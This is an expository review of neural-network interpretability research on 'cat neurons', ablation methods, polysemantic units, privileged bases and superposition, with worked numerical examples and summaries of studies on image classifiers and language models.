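Selective units may also matter more while a network is learning than afterwards. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked a 50-layer network as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first few passes through the training pictures, then fell. Removing selective units from these layers harmed performance most during this period, although it always did less harm than removing random units. Suppressing selectivity from the start made the trained network less accurate, but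 suppressing it only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference.

This conflicts with the gain in accuracy that Leavitt and Morcos found in a smaller network, but the size of the network or the data may explain the difference. Ranadive and colleagues also found that, throughout training, removing selective units from the last group of layers did more damage than removing random ones. A "cat neuron" is more likely to matter to the finished network if it is close to the output.

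### Whether other units could take over

A unit can be necessary without being the only one that carries the concept. If the output in the two-unit example took its input only from the first cat unit, removing that unit would stop the network from recognizing cats, even though the second unit still carried the same information. Ablation tests only whether the trained network depends on a unit.

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, tested whether the information in one channel was also available from others, using image classifiers trained on 100 categories of small photographs. They removed 2,720 channels one at a time and replaced each with an estimate of its activation based on eight other channels in the same layer. Among removals that had done more than trivial damage, the replacement helped in 84 per cent of cases and repaired a median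 of 69 per cent of the damage. Most of what these channels contributed could therefore be recovered from other channels in the same layer, although the network had not been using those channels for it.

Among channels about equally relevant to the task, neighbours tended to repair more of the damage when they could better predict the missing channel (a correlation of 0.22). The channel's own relevance did not predict how much they could repair. The effects are modest, and the strongest evidence comes from small photographs, but they help to explain why selectivity is a poor guide to the damage from ablation. Removing a highly informative unit that has close substitutes may do less damage than removing a less informative unit that has none.

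The sentiment neuron classified film reviews very well on its own, but Leavitt and Morcos report that when Donnelly and Roegiest removed it in 2019, the effects on performance were equivocal. Redundancy may also explain this result, since other units may have carried much of the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports similar evidence from a language model. Removing one readable unit had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, but removing the corresponding direction from all the units that shared it made its predictions noticeably worse.

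Recent experiments on groups of units have produced much clearer effects. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model whose face-selective units are clustered together on a simulated sheet. Suppressing these units reduced face identification almost to zero but left identification of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Steering 15 per cent of them was enough to make the model report a face for nearly every input. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that, in an audio model, removing category-specific neurons harmed performance on those categories more than removing random neurons did.

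Not every selective group of neurons matters, however. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) reports that restoring 36 neurons selective for speckle, a grainy kind of noise, did not improve the output of an image-reconstruction network.

The clearest cases of necessity involve very few neurons close to the output. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a transformer trained on a number puzzle, using boards on which two cells were ready to fill. Mean ablation of the final-layer neuron or neurons tied to one cell lowered the probability of that cell's correct digit by 0.59 and barely affected the other cell. A single unit near the output can therefore be necessary, but image classifiers, the source of most evidence on "cat neurons", usually rely on groups of units. The claim that only one unit carries the information has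 much less support, because researchers have often found the same information in other units when they looked for it.

### Activations the network has never met

Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance, because it may give the rest of the network values that never occur in normal use. Suppose a unit's activation is 12 for cats and 10 for everything else. Only the difference of 2 carries information about cats, but setting the unit to zero also removes the constant 10 that later layers have adapted to. The resulting errors may have nothing to do with cats. Mean ablation largely avoids this problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that it removes the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keeps what they have in common.

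Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation, which fixes a unit at its average activation, did significantly more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than zero ablation, which sets it to 0. A likely reason is that many units in such networks are inactive most of the time. If a unit is at 0 for 90 per cent of pictures and at 10 for the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes, while 0 is its usual state. In transformers, zero ablation generally does more damage, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), because every component adds its output to a vector that later layers share.

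*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes searching for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a unit's activation. Using zero or the mean does at least as much damage, and any extra damage comes from the choice of value, not from the loss of information.

No choice of constant solves the problem completely, because a combination of activations can be unfamiliar even when each one is normal. The two identical cat units are always both on or both off. Removing one while a cat is in view leaves the other on alone, a pattern that never occurred in training. If a later unit responds whenever the two differ, ablation will activate it for the first time, and its effect on the output may make no sense because training never shaped it.

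Researchers can reduce this risk by replacing a unit's activation with its activation on another real input. The choice of replacement can change the conclusion. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examined neurons that help to distinguish machine-written from human text. For text from five of six language models, mean ablation of the selected neurons lowered a classifier's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, about as little as ablating random neurons. In a second test, which replaced activations with realistic ones, the neurons turned out to be partly necessary.

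## Polysemanticity: units that respond to several unrelated things

One unit in Inception-V1 responds strongly to cat faces, but it also responds to the fronts of cars and to cats' legs. Someone who tested it mainly on pictures of cats could mistake it for a cat detector. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Researchers call a unit that responds to only one thing monosemantic.

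Selectivity scores cannot detect polysemanticity, because a unit that responds to cats and cars can have the same low precision for cats as one that responds to fur. The hypothetical fur unit also responded to foxes, rabbits and fur coats, but fur is common to all of these, whereas cats and cars have no obvious feature in common. Only the units' false alarms distinguish the two cases. Nobody reported which pictures Google's 2012 cat neuron misclassified, so it may have been polysemantic too.

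*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes similar units in the last hidden layers of an image classifier. Searches for the image that most activated one of these units often ended at the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image they started from. Other units in those layers had a single theme, such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

### Ruling out a shared property

A cat's face and the front of a car both have two round, shiny things side by side, with a mouth or a grille below. If the unit responded to that layout, it would have a single meaning, though not one that people have a name for.

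Olah and colleagues reject this explanation because of evidence from feature visualisation. Whatever appears in a synthetic image is there because it raised the unit's activation, so a unit that responded only to the layout should produce pairs of discs with no particular surface. The images for this unit show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. The legs are the hardest to explain by a shared layout, since they have nothing like eyes or headlights. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* is a little more cautious, ruling out a common property only "as far as anyone can tell".

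That caution seems right, because Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic images and photographs produce quite different activations through much of this network. The images also can't rule out that the layout contributes to the response along with the fur and the metal. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that another kind of unit in Inception-V1 detects curves, including its responses to simple drawn shapes, the weights leading into it, and a version of the detector that they built by setting the weights by hand. The first two would be especially useful for the cat-and-car unit. Drawings of two discs above a bar would show whether the layout alone activates it, and the incoming weights would show whether detectors for fur and detectors for car parts feed it separately. *Zoom In* doesn't report either for this unit.

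Polysemantic units make it harder to work out what a network computes from its weights. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and changing that weight changes all of them.

### A car detector that feeds dog detectors

The same network contains a unit that detects only cars, in a layer somewhat past the middle. It responds to windows above wheels, using input from detectors in earlier layers. Olah and colleagues found that this unit feeds a number of units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, rather than another dedicated car unit.

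The network had already separated out the cars before it mixed them with dogs, so the mixed units do not result from a failure to tell the two apart in its middle layers. Olah and colleagues suggest that mixing saves units when a layer has too few for everything it represents. A later layer can recover the dog signal as long as dogs and cars seldom appear in the same picture, a condition that the two-unit code in the first section also depended on. Olah and colleagues inferred the circuit from the weights of one network and report no ablation to test it.

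Inception-V1 also has some units that detect dog heads facing left and others that detect dog heads facing right. The two pathways run side by side for three layers, each inhibiting the other, and then join in units that respond to a head facing either way. These units combine two detectors, just as the dog units that also respond to cars do, but they wouldn't usually be called polysemantic because both inputs are dog heads. So you can't tell from the wiring into a unit alone whether it has one meaning or two.

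### Are single units special at all?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that there was no reason to expect each unit to have only one meaning. They collected the images that most activated particular units, then did the same for random directions, in which each unit in the layer is given a randomly chosen weight. They tested a convolutional network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, using images that the networks had not been trained on.

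The images that activated a unit most strongly usually had something in common, but so did the top images for a random direction in activation space. Among the digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. They did not test the cat neuron in Google's 2012 network this way, because they used that network only in a separate experiment on slightly altered images that fool a classifier.

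The evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion. They judged the images by eye, showed a few rows of each kind and gave no scores. Some of their descriptions were also very loose. They described one unit as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. Many sets of digits will fit a description that allows either of two features.

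A more basic weakness is that a unit and a mixture of units can have the same top images. Take a layer with a cat unit and a dog unit, each with an activation of 10 for its own animal and 0 for everything else. The direction 0.8 × cat + 0.6 × dog has a value of 8 for cats and 6 for dogs. Its top images all show cats, like the cat unit's, even though it responds three-quarters as strongly to dogs. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis does not explain how a layer behaves on inputs other than the top images. The rotation test in Network Dissection, which used labelled concepts instead of judgement by eye, clearly favoured single units.

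### Why the axes can matter

A layer without a nonlinearity gives training no reason to put concepts on its axes. Consider two units whose weighted sums h₁ and h₂ are 5 and 0 for a cat, and 0 and 5 for a car. The following rotation mixes them:

h₁′ = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂

h₂′ = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

The rotation changes the cat's (5, 0) to (4, −3) and the car's (0, 5) to (3, 4), so neither new axis stands for cats. But the next layer can undo the rotation. If a later unit detected cats with weights of 1 and 0, changing the weights to 0.8 and −0.6 gives it the same inputs as before, 5 for the cat and 0 for the car. This works for any rotation, so the network's behavior can't depend on which axes it uses.

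This changes if each unit applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common rule that turns negative sums into zero. The original values are never negative here, so the rule does not change them. The rotated cat changes from (4, −3) to (4, 0), and the later unit receives 3.2 instead of 5. New weights could correct this particular error, but they cannot recover the lost information. An ambiguous picture with original sums of 3.2 and 2.4 also ends up at (4, 0) after the rotation, so the rotated layer cannot distinguish it from the clear cat, although the original layer can.

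Renumbering the units does no harm, but almost any other rotation changes what a layer of this kind computes. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way are called a privileged basis. (The rotation in Network Dissection did no such harm because the team applied it after the nonlinearity.)

The cat-and-car unit has just this kind of nonlinearity, so a privileged basis does not ensure that each unit has one meaning.

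If the axes were arbitrary, two networks trained separately could hold the same information in differently rotated forms, and the units of one would have no close match in the other. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) compared the axes of several brain systems and of convolutional networks in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images. Using these axes required fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than using other axes.

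So the units that form are not an accident of one training run. This is weaker evidence that each unit has a single meaning. If every network had a unit that responded to both cats and cars, those units would match across networks but still be polysemantic.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the choice of axes affects performance. They trained 180 networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, rewarding some for matching one layer of a reference network and others for differing from it. For every layer they tried, the networks that matched were more accurate, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. They take this as support for the idea that nonlinearities make some axes better than others. The support is only moderate, because their measure of alignment reflects the information in the whole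 layer as well as the individual units, so a network trained to differ from a good reference may also lose useful information. An experiment that changed only the axes and kept the information fixed would separate the two effects.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) proposes a more direct test, which measures whether activation vectors are spread evenly in all directions or cluster around some of them. It extends the earlier experiments with rotated axes to any network that might have a privileged basis.

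### Separate ranges for separate concepts

A polysemantic neuron would be less of a problem if its activation showed which concept was present, for example by being around 2 for one concept and around 7 for another. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) claims that language models work roughly like this. The neurons it studies are coordinates of the vector passed between layers, mostly in the second-to-last layer. These coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, so the argument for a privileged basis applies to them less directly than to MLP neurons. The concepts are the labels in text datasets, such as the four news topics world, sports, business, and science or technology.

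Their first finding is that polysemanticity is very common, but this follows from how they define it. For each label, they listed the 30 per cent of coordinates with the largest average activation, ignoring sign, and counted a coordinate as polysemantic if it appeared on more than one list. In GPT-2, the lists for favourable and unfavourable film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent expected by chance. However, a coordinate that is large for all text would appear on both lists whatever it represents. The two labels are also related, so appearing on both lists does not show that a coordinate responds to unrelated things.

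The second finding is more interesting. For a given label, the activations of a coordinate nearly always followed something close to a bell curve. The team defined the range for that label as everything within 2.5 standard deviations of its average:

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

They then set coordinates to zero only when their activation fell in the range for a target label, and compared this with setting the same coordinates to zero for every input. They did this to half of the coordinates in GPT-2 and 30 per cent of those in Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

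| Model and texts | Target label, always zero | Target label, range only | Other labels, always zero | Other labels, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia entries | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia entries | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using the range did about as much damage to the target and less to everything else. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. But the damage to other labels in Llama was still severe, which suggests that the ranges overlap a lot.

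The paper's figures confirm this, although its abstract reports "minimal overlap". In BERT, the ranges overlapped by less than a quarter in 86 per cent of comparisons between types of encyclopedia entry, compared with 27 per cent in Llama. For emotions in Llama, the overlap was less than a quarter in only 4 per cent of comparisons and more than three-quarters in 42 per cent. Haider and colleagues had trained BERT and GPT-2 further on the labels in question, but not Llama. The layer just before a classifier's output has to separate the labels somehow, so the largely separate ranges in BERT may reflect that extra training more than how language models normally store concepts.

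The range is also wide. If a coordinate averages 2 for business news and 3 for sports news, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, the range for business runs from −0.5 to 4.5. That range includes about 93 per cent of the sports stories, and the sports average would have to be around 7 for it to exclude nearly all of them. Two averages can differ reliably over thousands of texts and still be of little use for telling which concept a single activation stands for.

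*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) summarises contrary findings. When researchers divided a neuron's activations into segments, the neuron's different categories were spread across the segments rather than confined to separate ones. Segments with higher activations tended to contain a less mixed set of categories. This fits the examples from image classifiers, in which a unit's strongest responses make it look more selective than it is.

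### How many meanings does a neuron have?

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to count the concepts that each neuron responds to. A language model described the texts that activated a neuron most, then split the descriptions into single conditions, such as "activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering program grouped conditions with similar wording, and each group counted as one concept. The method then improved a description for each group by checking how well it predicted the neuron's activations.

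In four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neurons responded to an average of between 4.5 and 5.5 concepts each. The averages were between 2.2 and 2.5 in Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The team examined only the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, and these may well respond to more concepts than the rest.

The descriptions in the examples are much more closely related than cats and cars. One Llama neuron received six descriptions, all about programming, including "#" at the start of a Python comment, a plus sign that marks an added line of code, unfinished code and faulty code. Another neuron received three: the town of Rolla, towns known for a particular institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. The first two are special cases of the third. Liu and colleagues counted groups of descriptions, and a language model can easily write several descriptions of a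 neuron that responds to one broad thing. Their figures are good evidence that a single short description leaves out much of what a neuron responds to, but much weaker evidence that a typical neuron responds to five unrelated things.

### Unrelated for whom?

Whether two things are unrelated depends on who is classifying them. A zoologist would say that a unit that responds to whales and herring combines two distantly related groups of animals, but a fisherman might see it as a unit for things in the sea. Plaut and McClelland raised the same problem about a unit for toast. The programming neuron has one meaning for most readers but perhaps six for a programmer. The cat-and-car unit may also have a single meaning that people have no word for.

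Researchers can test this objection, though not by finding more examples, since someone would have to sort those too. The objection implies that some property common to cats and cars activates the unit, so pictures that have the proposed property but show neither cats nor cars should activate it as well. If none of these pictures do, and the unit responds to cats and cars only when the fur or the metal is there, the proposed property isn't what activates it, though the objector can propose another.

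What the network does with the unit's activation offers a better test. Suppose the unit has an activation of 6 for both cats and cars. A fur unit beside it has an activation of 4 for cats and a wheel unit 4 for cars, and each is otherwise 0. The next layer has two units that use the ReLU rule:

cat = ReLU(shared + fur − 2 × wheel)

car = ReLU(shared + wheel − 2 × fur)

For a picture of a cat, the "cat" detector gives 10 and the "car" detector gives 0, because its sum, −2, is negative. Raising the shared unit from 6 to 7 raises "cat" to 11 and leaves "car" at 0. For a picture of a car, the same change raises "car" to 11 and leaves "cat" at 0. The shared unit therefore has two different effects, and the other units in the layer determine which one occurs. If it fed only a detector for "something facing the camera", raising it would have the same effect in both cases, and it would be fair to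 say that it had one meaning in that network, even if that meaning seemed odd to us.

Researchers could run this test without deciding in advance which things are related. They could group the inputs that activate a unit according to how the layer's other units respond, then raise the unit's activation slightly for each group and compare which outputs change. The answer would often be a matter of degree. For example, raising an "animal" unit might make different breeds more likely for cats and for dogs, but make "lorry" less likely for both. Researchers could compare the results with those for the units that respond to dog heads facing either way, since nobody disputes that those units have one meaning.

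Some dog units also respond to cars, but an earlier layer has a unit that responds only to cars, which is partial evidence that the network itself distinguishes cars from dogs. If a later layer separates the two again, the distinction belongs to the network and does not depend on an observer's categories.

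## Superposition: storing more concepts than there are units

Olah and colleagues suspected that Inception-V1 mixed dogs with cars because the layer had too few units for everything it had to represent. The superposition hypothesis extends this idea to polysemantic units in general. According to the hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has units if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. A layer of 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. When a layer represents more features than it has units, some units have to respond to several features.

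Researchers had proposed that networks could store more concepts than they have units before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do so under certain conditions.

### What the argument assumes

Superposition requires more useful features than dimensions. This seems likely for photographs or text, where a network could use a detector for every dog breed, kitchen tool and famous person. But if a layer needed only 500 features and had 1,000 units, every feature could have its own unit, and polysemantic units would need some other explanation.

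Superposition works only if few of the features are active at once. When features' directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, an error known as interference. In 1,000 dimensions, a well-spread set of directions has a typical overlap of about 0.03, so one other active feature shifts a reading by about 3 per cent of that other feature's strength, which is tolerable. With 100 others active at the same strength, the errors would typically add up to about 0.3 times that strength, or about 3 times if they all had the same sign. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a proof that the required width grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once, if one fixed set of weights has to read every combination of them. If most features were active most of the time, a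 layer would do better to represent fewer of them.

The features also have to be roughly linear, meaning that the layer's activation vector is close to a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Otherwise, the number of directions would not equal the number of features. For example, a single unit could represent cat, car and violin with activations of 1, 2 and 3. This would store three concepts in one dimension without superposition, but a later unit could not detect "car" with one weight and one threshold, because 2 lies between the other two values.

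Finally, the network has to remove the interference between concepts, which a nonlinearity such as a ReLU can do. Suppose a unit without a nonlinearity has an activation of 1 for cats and −1 for cars. In the next layer, a ReLU unit with a weight of 1 gives 1 for cats and 0 for cars, and one with a weight of −1 does the reverse. Both outputs are correct unless a cat and a car appear together and their activations cancel out. Without the ReLU, the "cat" output would be −1 for every car. Shi and colleagues calculate that even the best linear readout captures only half of the variation in each of two such features, however rare they are.

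### Three concepts in two units

Cat, car and violin can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Cat is then (1, 0), car is (−0.5, 0.87) and violin is (−0.5, −0.87), and the dot product of any two is −0.5. A later unit detects a concept by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that concept's direction and applying ReLU.

| Active concepts | Activation vector | Cat reading | Car reading | Violin reading |
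|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| violin | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only a cat is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU removes the two negative ones. The network therefore recovers the exact strength of any concept that appears alone. When a cat and a car appear together, the cat and car readings are each half of what they should be. When all three concepts appear, their directions cancel and the layer is in the same state as if none were present.

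If each concept is active independently on 1 per cent of inputs, two or more are active together on about 0.03 per cent (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). Giving cat and car a unit each and dropping violin causes an error on every input with a violin, which is 1 per cent of inputs. Sharing the units causes about a thirtieth as many errors, but some of them affect cat and car, which have no errors when they have their own units. The advantage of sharing shrinks as the concepts become more common. If each is active on half of inputs, both schemes cause errors on half of inputs.

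A more elaborate readout does better still. It takes the three dot products before ReLU, subtracts the lowest from each and multiplies the results by two-thirds. For a cat and a car, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which become 1, 1 and 0. This readout is correct when any one or two concepts are active and fails only when all three are, which happens on one input in a million. So how much two units can store depends partly on the readout. But no readout can identify all three concepts together, because they produce the same activation vector as an empty input.

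The first unit in this layer helps represent cars and violins as well as cats, although it looks like a cat unit because its activation is 1 for cats and negative for everything else. Setting it to zero makes the network miss every cat, but it also lowers the readings for cars and violins from 1 to 0.75. The scheme works equally well if the whole triangle is rotated by 45 degrees, because the original readings stay the same. The cat's direction then becomes (0.71, 0.71), which depends equally on both units.

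### The toy model

Whether training finds such arrangements is a separate question. Elhage and colleagues, who were mostly at Anthropic, tested it on networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated lists of n artificial features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

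h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between directions, as in the triangle. The constants b can be negative, in which case they cancel small positive interference. Training minimised the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Importance stands for how much a feature would help a real network with its task. For example, a detector for floppy ears is very useful to a network that has to distinguish dog breeds.

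In a version without ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second, summed over pairs of different features, measures the interference between them. In a linear network, representing more than m features never lowers the loss, because interference raises the second term by at least as much as the extra features lower the first. With ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss when only one feature is active, so the balance between the two terms changes as features become sparser.

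With five features and two dimensions, the networks represented more features as Elhage and colleagues increased the sparsity. When features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which ReLU alone cannot remove. Slightly negative constants in the network cancelled this overlap but also weakened the real signal, and longer direction vectors made up for the loss.

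The change from one strategy to the next is abrupt. With two features and one dimension, a network can keep the first feature, keep the second, or represent both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, training ten networks at each setting. The best solution changed suddenly at certain values, both in the trained networks and in the team's calculations.

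Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler model to work out how sparse features must be to share dimensions. In the model's best solution, the most important features have their own dimensions and the least important have none. Those in between share dimensions, but only if their values are more prone to extremes than a bell curve, as measured by kurtosis. A feature that is simply on or off meets this condition if it is on less than about 21 per cent of the time.

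With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed regular shapes:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these arrangements also solve the old physics problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel each other. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry was probably at least partly specific to their model. Their results on features that are not independent are more likely to carry over to real networks. Features that always occurred together tended to have directions at right angles, while features that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions. If real networks behave similarly, features that share units should seldom appear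 together.

Because of interference, the reading for "cat" in a network with superposition also depends slightly on many unrelated features, so small changes to all of them can add up to a large error. As superposition increased, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes. Elhage and colleagues didn't claim that this is why real image classifiers are easy to fool, since there are other good explanations.

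### When the units have a nonlinearity of their own

These networks apply no nonlinearity to the m numbers in the middle, so the axes of that layer are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with ReLU on the middle layer, which gives the layer a privileged basis. This version had ten features of decreasing importance and five units. They trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss.

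| How often each feature is active | Features represented | Units with one feature | Shared units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 to 50% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 to 8% | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, each feature activates a pair of units, and five units form exactly ten pairs. This is one of the sparse distributed codes that Hinton and his successors had described, and here training produced it without anyone designing it.

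The middle rows are the most relevant to the cat neuron because they show that the same layer can contain both units with a single meaning and units with several. Finding one unit with a single meaning is therefore little evidence about its neighbours. When each feature was active 20 to 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features kept their own units. This suggests that a "cat" unit would be more likely in a network for which cats are both common and important.

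But five units are very few, and this network didn't need the nonlinearity in its middle layer. When Elhage and colleagues allowed it, training shifted the units into a range where ReLU had no effect. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Storing features and computing with them

The networks described so far only store features and return them. A layer in a working network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "cat indoors" from "cat" and "indoors", and it has to do so from inputs that already mix features.

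To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, now with values between −1 and 1. One feature needs two ReLU units, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −0.6, the first unit gives 0 and the second 0.6. A network with three features and six units learned exactly this solution. They report that networks can also compute absolute values in superposition, with units shared between features. Superposition can therefore support computation as well as storage, at least for this very simple function.

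However, computing with features takes many more units than storing them. According to work by Adler and Shavit, cited by Shi and colleagues, the number of on-or-off features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, so doubling the width squares the number. For one family of computations on these features, a fixed-depth network with m units can produce at most on the order of m²/log m results, so doubling the width allows less than four times as many. Estimates of how many concepts "fit" in a layer usually concern storage, so they overstate what a network can do with those concepts.

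### Shared units without superposition

Superposition makes some units polysemantic, but units can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if a layer has one cat unit and one dog unit, rotating it can make the two concepts share units. Their directions stay at right angles, so rotating the axes back gives each concept its own unit again. If cat, car and violin are stored in two dimensions, no rotation can give each concept its own unit.

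Training can also make two features share a unit by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough units to give every feature its own. The random weights at the start of training sometimes linked one unit to two features, and training then strengthened both links. They call this incidental polysemanticity, and they found that it can arise from noise in the units or from a penalty that encourages sparse activity.

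Spare units make these accidents rarer but don't eliminate them. If each of 100 features starts out most strongly linked to a random one of 1,000 units, any two features have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit. There are 4,950 pairs of features, so about five pairs would share a unit on average, even though 100 units would be enough to give each feature its own.

In language models, a neuron can appear to respond to several concepts when the inputs merely share a word (*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, 2026). For example, a neuron that is active for both the animal "bat" and the sporting "bat" may just be detecting the word.

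If features share a unit because the layer lacks room, a wider layer should reduce the sharing. If they share it by accident, different random starting weights should change which features are grouped together. Shi and colleagues argue that proving superposition requires recovering more features from a layer than it has dimensions. A list of what each unit responds to can't prove this, even if it includes many unrelated things. By this standard, the cat-and-car unit is consistent with superposition but doesn't establish it.

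### Evidence from language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for dedicated and shared neurons in seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They tested more than 100 properties of text, including the language of a passage, the tense of a verb and the occupation of a person mentioned. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from at most k neurons. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with many, the property may have its own neuron.

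The signs of superposition were clearest in the early MLP layers. Many neurons there responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases, and the models represented a compound such as "social security" with a combination of these neurons. For example, suppose one neuron responds to "social security", "apple pie" and "prime number", and another to "social security", "high school" and "blood test". Neither neuron alone identifies a phrase, but only "social security" activates both. Hinton and colleagues used the same principle in 1986 to pick out the meaning of "cat".

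English has far more such phrases than a layer has neurons, and most of them are rare, so two of the hypothesis's assumptions hold. In toy models, units that take part in superposition have large incoming weights and negative constants. Gurnee and colleagues found that this combination was much more marked in the first quarter of the MLP layers than in the rest. This evidence is indirect, because it relies on the toy models being a good guide.

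Neurons in the middle layers more often seemed to have one meaning, usually some general property of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. But a neuron can seem to represent a general property when it responds to something narrower. To test for a property of a whole passage, a probe can use each neuron's average activation over that passage. A neuron that responds only to French nouns would do well on such a test for French, because practically every French passage contains some. Its low recall on individual words would reveal this, but only if someone checked.

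The result also depends on the comparison texts. If a probe for politicians compares their names with random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will pass as a politician neuron. So will a neuron that responds to anything political, if the probe compares politicians' names only with other people's names. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that their methods could not prove that any neuron had only one meaning.

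Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average. Some properties had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, and others split into finer properties with separate neurons, but many did not change or changed without a clear pattern. So a bigger network does not necessarily give each concept its own unit. This fits with the result from the larger copy of Google's cat network, whose best neurons were less selective than the original's.

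### Overlap and the size of a model

If superposition causes errors through interference, widening a model should reduce those errors at a predictable rate. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed this as a reason larger language models predict text better. They used a version of the toy model and controlled how much superposition occurred by adjusting how training shrinks or enlarges the weights.

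When the network represented only the most common features, its loss depended on how often the features it left out occurred. When it represented all the features with overlaps, its loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. This held for many different distributions of feature frequency. The loss falls this way because the square of the typical overlap between many well-spread directions is about 1/m, so doubling m halves the squared error from interference.

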